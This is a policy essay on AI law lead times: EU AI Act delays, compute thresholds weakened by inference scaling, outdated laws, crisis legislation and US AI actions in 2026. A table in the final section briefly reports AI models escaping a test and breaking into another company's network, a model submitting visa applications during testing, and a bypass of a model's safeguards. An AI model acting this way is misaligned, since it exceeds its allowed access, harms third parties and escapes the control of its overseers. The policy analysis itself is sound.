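Negotiation accounts for about half of the timetable for stand-alone systems and 45% for systems in products. The postponement, the subject of most of the recent argument, accounts for 20% and 14%. Without it, the timetable would have been 63 months for stand-alone systems and 75 for systems in products, almost the same as the GDPR's 76.

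It is harder to say how much of the postponement was due to late standards, missing authorities or political pressure, because all three came at once. The target date for the standards slipped by about 20 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2026, which is longer than the extra time either group of companies gained. The original plan gave providers of stand-alone systems 15 months between finished standards and binding duties. The new one gives them 11, and fewer for any standard that arrives in 2027. Late standards can therefore explain the whole postponement, even without lobbying.

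Part of the delay may have been avoidable. If standards are late, the act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption of conformity. A spokesperson raised the possibility of "alternative solutions" in April 2025, according to Kroet (2025). If the Commission had started writing specifications in September 2025, after the second missed deadline, and had taken nine months, as the Code of Practice did, companies could have had 11 months to prepare and the stand-alone rules could have applied in May 2027, a delay of nine months instead of 16. This estimate is optimistic, because the Commission's request covers ten areas, which is a lot more work than one code, and national governments would have had to approve the specifications.

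On that basis, late standards account for nine to 16 months of the stand-alone delay, and the decision to wait for them accounts for the rest, up to seven months. Delays in naming regulators probably added nothing further, since the standards were going to take longer, but those delays would have become the main obstacle if the standards had arrived on time.

Pressure over competitiveness helps explain why the Commission chose to wait. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article by the public-policy scholar Philip Haynes, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial uses of AI, and large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time. This pressure is easier to see in the content of the Omnibus than in its dates. The Omnibus removed machinery, an important German industry, from the direct scope of the high-risk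 rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems in products will count as high-risk.

### Was the postponement needed, or did it only buy time?

Parliament and the Council argued that the new dates were needed to make compliance workable. In the preamble to the Omnibus, they said that keeping the original date without standards or regulators in place would have raised companies' costs unjustifiably. They also warned that national authorities might interpret the same duty differently. In its announcement of the vote, *AI Act* (2026), Parliament said that postponement would "prevent legal uncertainty" and leave the law's main provisions in place.

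Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, disagrees. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She argues that the act overregulates and imposes too much on high-risk systems, so companies will face much the same burden in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026. Haynes reports that some civil society groups object for the opposite reason, seeing the Omnibus as a retreat from rights that campaigners had fought hard to win.

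The official account is right that the standards were late. CEN and CENELEC had reported serious delays more than a year before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so the standards were not a pretext. The postponement was also limited, since the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models started on time. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating it as a broad pause. But "cosmetic" seems too strong for a law that exempts a whole industry from direct application.

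Raposo's point about time is harder to answer. A postponement only helps if the missing standards and guidance arrive before the new dates, and the Omnibus does little to ensure that. Under it, the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time", but the standards bodies have no new deadline. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, three months before providers of stand-alone systems need it. Guidelines on combining the act with product-safety law are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules for products apply.

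The new dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are delayed again. Parliament and the Council would have to pass another amendment. If that took as long as the Omnibus, the Commission would need to propose it by about March 2027 for it to be in force before the stand-alone rules apply.

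## Which laws were overtaken by the technology they were written for?

OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act and five days after China issued its first rules on AI-generated content. Lawmakers in both places then had to write new rules for it. An older American law on email privacy worked for nearly twenty years before its central assumption stopped being true. The laws that have lasted longest set a broad standard, such as the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used in 2026 to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI.

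A law can go out of date in three ways. Its categories may not cover a new kind of system, its numerical threshold may stop tracking the risk, or its assumptions about how people use the technology may turn out to be false. Long lead times make all three more likely, because a law that takes five years to come into force is based on five-year-old knowledge of the technology from the start.

### The AI Act's missing category

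The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by "intended purpose", the use a provider offered them for. The technique inside the software mattered little, and CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, calls the original design technologically neutral. The company that provided the finished system carried most of the responsibility.

That logic did not work for a model with no particular purpose. The same language model can write a poem or mark an exam, depending on what its user types. The 2021 draft would have placed the heavy duties on whoever turned the model into an exam-marking product, perhaps a small firm that knew nothing about the model's training data and could not change it.

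Such models already existed. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its draft, but few people outside the field were using it. Lawmakers filled the gap in stages:

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Compromise draft in the Council | Mostly left out, unless someone gave the system a high-risk use |
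| December 2022 | Council's position | High-risk requirements to apply, with the details left to a later Commission act |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for developers of "foundation models" on risks, data and documentation |
| December 2023 | Political deal | Duties for all general-purpose models, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk" |

The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's release, so it had drafted its text before the public had seen a capable chatbot. Parliament had another six months and wrote duties for the developers of the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct in November 2023, but the final act kept the duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must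 also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Luckily, Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the act, so they could add a chapter to it. If they had adopted it in 2022, they would have needed a second law to cover ChatGPT. The addition may not have delayed the act much, since the trilogues were no longer than the GDPR's, but it changed the kind of law they were making. CERRE describes the chapter as a parallel regime, and its use of training-compute thresholds as a significant shift from the original approach.

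### China's rules on deep synthesis

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued its deep synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022. "Deep synthesis" was its term for using deep learning and similar techniques to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Providers had to tell users when content was synthetic and label it. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, calls the provisions a striking example of rapid obsolescence. ChatGPT came out five days later and raised worries about jobs and education that the provisions did not address, and hardly anyone outside Chinese regulatory circles used the term "deep synthesis".

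The regulator adopted a second set of rules in May 2023, this time using the phrase "generative AI". They took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after that release.

Neuillé's verdict is a little harsh on the first rules. They listed question-and-answer dialogue among the techniques they covered, so they applied to Chinese chatbots as soon as they took effect in January 2023. The 2023 measures still rely on them for labelling. But the duties in the first rules were too limited. The 2023 measures added more about training data, including a duty to use lawful sources, and required security assessments for services that could sway public opinion.

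China moved quickly partly because the regulator did not need a legislature's vote. It published a draft in April 2023, took comments, softened several duties and had binding rules four months later. An American agency can come close to that pace if Congress has already given it the power, as the agencies that implemented the No Surprises Act showed.

### Thresholds that count only training

Parliament and the Council chose training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations) used to train a model, to decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure and adds a revenue test for the largest developers.

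*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives good reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to check it. Compute also correlates with cost, so the rules fall on companies that can afford to comply. The other measures the study considered do worse on these criteria.

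The weakness is that training is no longer the only way to turn computing power into capability. In September 2024, nine months after the EU deal, OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that improves its answers by working through a problem at length before replying. The computing power used to answer a request is called inference compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, reports that on some science and mathematics tests, reasoning models did as well as ordinary models of similar size would have done with ten times the training compute. Bengio and colleagues also find that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, though larger training runs still help.

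How far can this carry a model past a legal threshold? The philosopher Toby Ord reports an estimate that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more training compute (Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). If *g* is that gain, a model trained with *T* operations and run with *k* times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with about

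*T* × *g*^(log₁₀ *k*)

operations. Take a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and give it 10,000 times the usual inference compute. With *g* at 3, it performs like a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold and slightly below the American one. With *g* at 10, it matches a model trained with 10^28. Ord's own example uses the same inputs and arrives at 10^27, which is inside this range.

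The estimate may not hold for many models, because gains from inference often level off after it has grown a few hundred or a few thousand times, short of a factor of 10,000. OpenAI's o3, however, used about 10,000 times as much inference as the company's smallest reasoning model. Running a model this way is also expensive, so few people would do it for everyday tasks. But someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs only a few very good answers and may be willing to pay for them.

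Ord does not conclude that regulators should drop compute thresholds. Models trained with a great deal of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. But the threshold covers the models just behind them less and less reliably.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Training compute for leading language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a company that trained a model with 10^25 operations in late 2023 would have reached 2.5 × 10^26 two years later, though Ord thinks growth has since slowed. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The drafters of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. By April 2026, tens of models were expected to cross the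 threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

These two problems call for opposite corrections. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare companies that are no longer near the frontier, but it would also exempt more models that rely on inference. Lowering it would cover those models, along with dozens of harmless ones.

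### What regulators had done by 2026

The European Commission can change the training-compute threshold without reopening the act, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It had not changed the threshold by the end of July 2026, and its *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July, still shows 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute.

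The Commission knew about the problem well before then. In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, and that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans in September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April the Commission had still not committed to an update.

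The EU partly addresses inference through its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess a model's risks. This helps with models above the threshold, whose developers might otherwise test them with little inference compute. It doesn't help with a smaller model that becomes dangerous only when run at great length, unless the Commission designates that model.

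The US federal threshold ended when President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. California kept its threshold of 10^26 operations. Ord notes that the EU act lets regulators switch to a test based on capabilities, but California's SB 53 does not, so the state legislature would have to change the law.

In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari compared the EU act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none attaches an obligation to inference compute. Ansari then rated twenty ways to govern AI at the time of use, from monitoring requests to blocking them. Companies already use the technology behind fifteen of them. But the ratings assume a cooperative company, and none of the twenty would work against a determined state running its own models. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than asking a company how long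 it trained a model.

The training figure is also hard to check. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), finds no independent technical way to verify that a company has reported its training compute accurately or disclosed every relevant run.

### Email older than 180 days

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 became outdated because people's habits changed. The act required police to get a warrant to make a provider hand over a message it had stored for 180 days or less, but only a subpoena or a court order for an older message. A judge issues a warrant only on probable cause, whereas prosecutors can often obtain a subpoena without a judge's approval.

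The distinction made some sense in 1986. Storage was expensive, and people usually downloaded their messages to their own computers. Congress could reasonably assume that anyone who left a message on a company's machine for six months had abandoned it. Then storage became cheap. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a free gigabyte, far more than its rivals offered, and encouraged users to keep everything. Within a few years, millions of Americans had a long history of private email on company servers, and the act gave less protection to messages more than six months old.

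A court dealt with the problem before Congress did. Investigators looking into Steven Warshak, whose company sold herbal supplements, had obtained about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider without a warrant. In December 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that people reasonably expect the contents of their email to stay private, and that the act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government take them without a warrant. The court still allowed the evidence against Warshak because the agents had relied on the act in good faith.

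The ruling bound only four states, but the largest email providers began to demand warrants nationwide. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that it saw no principled basis for the 180-day distinction. The House voted 419 to 0 to abolish the distinction in April 2016, and did so again by voice vote in February 2017, but neither bill became law. Financial regulators that cannot obtain warrants asked the Senate for an exception, and some senators tried to attach wider surveillance powers.

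The outdated rule did less harm after 2010 than its text suggests. But the remedy came 24 years after the act and depended on the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, a broad standard from 1791. Courts can use the Constitution to strike down a law that gives the government too much power, but not to add a safety duty that a legislature forgot to impose on companies. They may therefore have no similar way to fix an AI law based on a mistaken premise.

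The AI Act may rest on an outdated premise, that a model matters only once a company puts it on the market. Ord warns that developers could use large amounts of inference compute internally to generate training data and improve their next models, without anyone outside the company knowing how capable the models had become. The compute would count towards the threshold, but on Ord's reading oversight begins only when the company places a model on the EU market. Legal scholars disagree about how far the gap extends. Ansari cites an analysis that finds the act applies to AI systems companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, though nobody has worked out what that would require at the time of use.

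### Why broad standards last longer

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the content of a duty in advance. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a judge or regulator to decide afterwards what it required. The 180-day limit and the 10^25 threshold are rules. The AI Act combines the two. "High impact capabilities" is a standard, and the compute figure is a rule for presuming that a model meets that standard.

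The FTC's main consumer-protection power is a standard that has, since 1938, banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce without listing them. The FTC has applied the ban to radio advertising, online privacy policies and careless storage of customers' data without a new statute. According to CBS News, the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

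The GDPR similarly applied to ChatGPT because it requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, whatever the technology. At the end of March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about a month. At the time, the AI Act's negotiators had not agreed on any duties for such models.

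In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes the strongest general case for relying on laws like these. He argues that fraud, negligence and contract law already cover most harms from new technology, and that laws written for a particular technology are brittle because legislators cannot know how it will develop. Large companies also tend to shape such laws in their own favour. He accepts that the law must sometimes change but thinks changes should be rare, modest and general.

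Part of Dickinson's argument also counts against the FTC. He worries about officials who enforce the law selectively, and a broad standard gives them more room to do so. He would rather have judges develop the law case by case. A company under FTC investigation might reasonably ask why the agency chose it and what exactly it should have done differently.

That uncertainty can cause a case to fail. In 2013 the FTC brought a complaint against LabMD, a medical laboratory, over a leak of patient records discovered in 2008. The FTC ordered the company to maintain a reasonable security programme, but an appeals court threw out the order in 2018 because it was too vague to enforce. By then LabMD had stopped operating.

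Penalties under the standard can also take a long time. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It must obtain an order against the company and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges of deceiving users about privacy in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. The FTC could investigate Anthropic and OpenAI without any new law, but a first fine for deception would probably be years away.

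The law professor Louis Kaplow's classic 1992 economic analysis of this trade-off starts from who pays to work out what the law requires. The legislature or agency pays once for a rule, before anyone acts, whereas companies, regulators and courts pay each time a case arises under a standard. Rules are therefore better value for conduct that happens often and in much the same way, such as driving on a motorway, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

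On that reasoning, frontier AI is a good candidate for standards, because only a few companies build the models and their methods change every year. But regulators usually work out what a standard requires after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable for a misleading privacy policy, but much less so for the harms that worry forecasters such as Christiano, where there may be no chance to learn from the first case. A legislature that takes those harms seriously will want some duties that apply before any harm occurs, even if they become outdated.

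Rules and standards can also work together. SB 53 has a fairly precise rule that large developers must publish a safety framework. If a company then breaks the public promises in its framework, the FTC could plausibly treat that as deceptive. The rule could survive changes in technology because it does not prescribe which safeguards the framework must contain, but this also lets companies promise little.

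### Will the AI Act prove future-proof?

Experts disagreed on this even before most of the act applied. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) put the question to European researchers, officials, campaigners and a few people from industry in mid-2024. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out experts' disagreements and the reasons for them. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds.

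Thirty-four percent of the panel thought the act's risk-based approach was likely or very likely to prove future-proof as general-purpose AI improved, 24% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and 43% chose the middle of the scale. A much larger share, 81%, expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. One respondent had some hope for the act because it includes ways to update the law, but added that past updates had been slow.

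In the second round, respondents rated what would matter most for keeping the act up to date. Enough resources for enforcement came first, with 84% rating them somewhat or very important. The power to amend the rules through secondary legislation came next, at 78%. A technology-neutral definition of AI, which the EU has long treated as the main way to future-proof its laws, got 61%. Regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision before full compliance, came last. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that a law's durability depends more on whether institutions enforce and update it than on how well lawmakers draft it.

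The panel was small, with only two industry respondents in the first round and one in the second. Its members rated how important they thought each factor was, which is not evidence that the factor works. The history of EU telecoms law gives the conclusion some independent support. Ojanen and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, who found that the law had adapted to large changes in technology, but that legislators' commitment to applying it flexibly had weakened over time.

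The compute threshold is an early test of the panel's view. Lawmakers expected the number to become outdated and told the Commission to update it, but it was unchanged two years after the act entered into force. Better drafting would have made little difference, because the Commission already had the power it needed. The Commission may have had reasons to wait, since a higher threshold would free some companies from duties just as enforcement began, and any new number would soon need changing too.

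## Do lead times shrink after a crisis?

A crisis can cut the time Congress takes to pass a law to a few weeks, but it does much less to speed up the rules and regulators that have to follow. Six well-known American crisis laws took between 18 days and 22 months from the shock to the president's signature. Other shocks, some just as alarming, produced no federal law to prevent a repeat. In 2026 a run of AI incidents prompted the White House to act within weeks, though mostly through nonbinding requests and pledges. By early December Congress had not voted on any of the main frontier AI bills.

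### From shock to signature

| Law | Shock | Signed | Days | What lawmakers already had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 | A Treasury contingency memo |
| Patriot Act | Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 | Earlier requests for many of the same powers |
| 1962 drug amendments | American press reports on thalidomide, 15 July 1962 | 10 October 1962 | 87 | A bill from April 1961 |
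| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron files for bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | 30 July 2002 | 240 | No bill before Enron |
| 1938 drug law | FDA learns of the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, 14 October 1937 | 25 June 1938 | 254 | Bills going back to June 1933 |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 21 July 2010 | 674 | Published ideas, but no bill |

The 1938 drug law passed eight months after the first deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide. It took five years from its first bill, because makers of patent medicines and the newspapers that carried their advertisements had fought it since 1933. A Tennessee company had made the elixir by dissolving an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required the company to test it, and the FDA could seize the remaining bottles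 only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that they contained alcohol. Congress then required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, which earlier drafts of the law had not done.

The 1962 amendments also reused an existing bill, but the bill suited the crisis less well. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years investigating drug prices, and his bill was stuck when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects. Existing law had kept the drug off the American market, though doctors had given samples to some 20,000 patients. Congress tightened control of drug trials, which addressed the scandal, but it also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, which had nothing to do with thalidomide. It dropped Kefauver's main proposals on prices and patents.

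Sarbanes-Oxley, which tightened the auditing of public companies, looks much quicker if the count starts at the WorldCom scandal. The House had passed a bill in April 2002, and a Senate committee had approved a stronger one on 18 June. A week later the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to $3.8 billion of false accounting, and President Bush signed the law 35 days after that. The Patriot Act was a new text, but it included several surveillance powers that the Justice Department had asked for in the 1990s and Congress had refused. The attorney general sent Congress a draft eight days after the September 11 attacks.

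A law can pass quickly without a finished draft, however. The bank rescue was the fastest of the six, though the Treasury had started with only an outline its staff wrote in April 2008 and a three-page proposal. Congress was under pressure because delay could cause market losses within hours. When the House rejected the bill on 29 September, American share prices fell about 7% in a day, and the House passed a longer version four days later. Dodd-Frank was a response to the same crisis but reached the president 22 months after Lehman's collapse, by which time the panic had ended and banks had recovered enough to lobby hard.

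### Shocks that produced no law

These six laws are famous because they passed, so they make crises look more productive than they are. A fairer test would include cases like these:

| Shock | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, April 2010 | House passed a drilling safety bill that July; Senate never voted on it |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | Senate blocked wider background checks for gun buyers in April 2013 |
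| Equifax data breach, September 2017 | Made credit freezes free in 2018; passed no general data security law |
| Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data, March 2018 | Held hearings; passed no privacy law |
| East Palestine train derailment, February 2023 | A rail safety bill cleared a Senate committee and lapsed in January 2025 |

The credit bureau Equifax exposed the personal data of about 147 million people, nearly half the country. Nobody in Congress defended its security, but lawmakers already disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether it should let individuals sue. The breach resolved neither question. Regulators used existing laws to reach a settlement with the company in 2019.

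Sandy Hook counts against the idea that a sufficiently terrible event will force a law through. A bipartisan proposal won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the number needed to end debate. Congress passed a gun law in June 2022, 32 days after another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas. That response looks very fast when measured from Uvalde, but campaigners had waited nearly ten years since Sandy Hook.

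Both lists are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often a shock produces a law. They do suggest that a determined minority in the Senate can block a bill even when the text is ready and the public is outraged. An AI crisis would probably run into existing disputes, as the Equifax breach did, because whether federal law should override state law is also one of the main disagreements over AI bills.

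### Quick laws and slow rules

A crisis shortens the first term of the lead time formula, enactment, but leaves rulemaking and operational capacity largely as they were. Dodd-Frank is the best-documented case because the law firm Davis Polk kept a running count of the rules it required:

| By July | Required rules finished | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 119 of 398 | 30% |
| 2013 | 155 of 398 | 39% |
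| 2014 | 208 of 398 | 52% |
| 2015 | 247 of 390 | 63% |
| 2016 | 274 of 390 | 70% |

Agencies took almost four years to finish half the rules required by the Dodd-Frank Act, about twice as long as Congress took to pass the act after Lehman's collapse. By July 2013, they had missed more than 60% of the deadlines that had come due. Some rules took far longer. The SEC did not finish its rule on recovering executives' bonuses after accounting errors until October 2022, twelve years after the act.

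The count gives a minor reporting form the same weight as a ban on speculative trading by banks, and agencies finished many of the important rules early. But the important rules were not quick either. Five agencies adopted the trading ban, known as the Volcker rule, in December 2013 and gave banks until July 2015, five years after the act, to comply.

Sarbanes-Oxley was faster at first. Congress gave the SEC 30 days to require chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, a duty that needed little more than a signature, and the SEC met the deadline. The act's most expensive requirement, an assessment of each company's internal financial controls, took effect for large companies in late 2004, more than two years after enactment. Congress eventually exempted small companies from the outside audit of those controls.

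The 1962 drug amendments took even longer to carry out. They required proof that drugs already on the market worked, and the FDA took until 1984 to settle most of those cases. Cybersecurity law has also been slow to take effect. After hackers breached government networks in 2020 and shut down a major fuel pipeline in 2021, Congress passed a law in March 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. They don't have to report until a federal agency finishes the detailed rule, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline.

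### Mistakes in laws passed quickly

Passing a law quickly leaves less time to catch errors. A House committee approved one version of the Patriot Act 36 to 0, but House leaders replaced it with another hours before the House voted. Congress partly compensated by setting 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, which forced it to reconsider them.

The bank rescue included a tax penalty for banks that paid their executives too much. A late change, made at the administration's request, limited it to banks that sold assets to the Treasury at auction. The Treasury then dropped the auctions and bought shares in the banks instead, so the penalty applied to no banks. Congress rewrote the pay limits in February 2009.

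Dodd-Frank became law with a mistake that its sponsors had already noticed. A section on derivatives exempted insured American banks from certain limits but left out the American branches of foreign banks, which do not carry federal deposit insurance. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the section, acknowledged the oversight on the Senate floor. Correcting it would have meant reopening the agreed text, so the Senate passed the bill anyway. Congress fixed the error in December 2014.

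Another section made credit-rating agencies legally liable for ratings quoted in sales documents. The agencies refused to let anyone quote their ratings, but SEC rules still required them for some bonds, so public sales of those bonds stopped. SEC staff waived the requirement the day after the president signed the act.

Laws that take longer also contain errors. One careless phrase in the 2010 health-care act, which Congress had worked on for more than a year, nearly ended insurance subsidies in most states before the Supreme Court upheld them in 2015. Some errors made after a crisis are easier to fix than others. The SEC waived its own rule in a day because it had the power to do so, whereas the foreign banks waited more than four years for Congress to act. A hurried AI law would need an agency with clear power to correct mistakes.

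### What the government did about AI in 2026

President Trump began his second term by removing federal constraints on AI. Fifteen months later the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The main reason was Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and withheld from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. More alarms followed over the summer and autumn:

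| Alarm | Response that followed | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic announces Mythos | 2 June: executive order on testing models before release | Federal agencies |
| June: officials learn of a way round the safeguards on an Anthropic model | 12 June: Commerce Department restricts two models | Anthropic, until 30 June |
| June: OpenAI prepares to release GPT-5.6 | 26 June: OpenAI limits the release at the administration's request | Nobody formally |
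| July: OpenAI models escape a test and break into another company's network | 29 September: accord between the president and six companies | Nobody |
| October: an Anthropic model under test submits visa applications | Task force tells companies to report incidents | No federal statute requires it |

The June order nearly did not happen. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount that the White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony in May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. They also point out that the cancelled order disclaimed any mandatory authority, so a few last-minute calls were enough to stop even a voluntary measure.

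The version Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars the use of that part of the order to create a mandatory licence. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) nevertheless describes a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach.

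Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which do bind companies and restrict what foreigners may receive. It directed Anthropic to immediately cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. The department let a small group of partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

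On 26 June OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved, and said it opposed making such a process permanent (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). No law required the restriction, but OpenAI's main rival had just lost two products overnight. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit congressional authority and contradict the June order. The think tank has long criticized Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The charge of contradiction is legally too strong, because Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing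 statutory powers. But "voluntary" is a poor description of a request from an administration that has just shown what it can do to a company.

Only a small group knows the standards a model must meet. The administration finished the testing framework in early August and had no plans to publish it (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A non-profit group sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month, but officials later declined to hand over the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

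### The accord and the December deadline

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and that the companies already took some of these measures or had already promised them. The accord leaves open turning the steps into law later.

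Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action came within days, after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By the middle of the month it had begun work under a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). California's SB 53 already required large developers to report serious incidents to the state.

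The accord had no deadlines until the Force and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), published on 6 December, lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee.

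These deadlines are short. The companies have 93 days from signing the accord to hire an auditor. But there is no deadline for finishing the audits, and the auditors will be in place a month before the standards they might audit against. The companies write those standards themselves. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor describing the accord as nonbinding. If a company broke its promises, the closest thing to a penalty would come from the FTC's ban on deceptive practices.

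### Fast action and the revoked 2023 order

President Biden's AI order, signed on 30 October 2023, shows how quickly executive action can disappear. Its main requirement for companies was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industry and national defence. Developers training the largest models had to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results. The Commerce Department was collecting information within about three months, far sooner than any of this century's crisis laws got a major new set of rules working.

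In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The rule was not final when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* traces events from that removal of Biden-era requirements to the interventions of June 2026, when the same administration wanted to see models before release and had to build a new process.

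Some of the 2023 effort survived. The American AI institute kept its staff and its working relations with developers under a new name, so the government had something to build on in 2026. Much less remained of the reporting duty. If the Commerce Department had finished its rule in 2024, a new administration would have needed further rulemaking to repeal it, with the legal risks that involves, which would have delayed repeal but not ruled it out.

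Statutes last longer, though they can be weakened. The 1938 drug law is still the basis of American drug regulation. Congress loosened Dodd-Frank in 2018 but left most of it in place. An administration can also stop enforcing a statute it dislikes, as recently happened at the consumer finance bureau, but the duties remain in law for states, courts or a later president to enforce.

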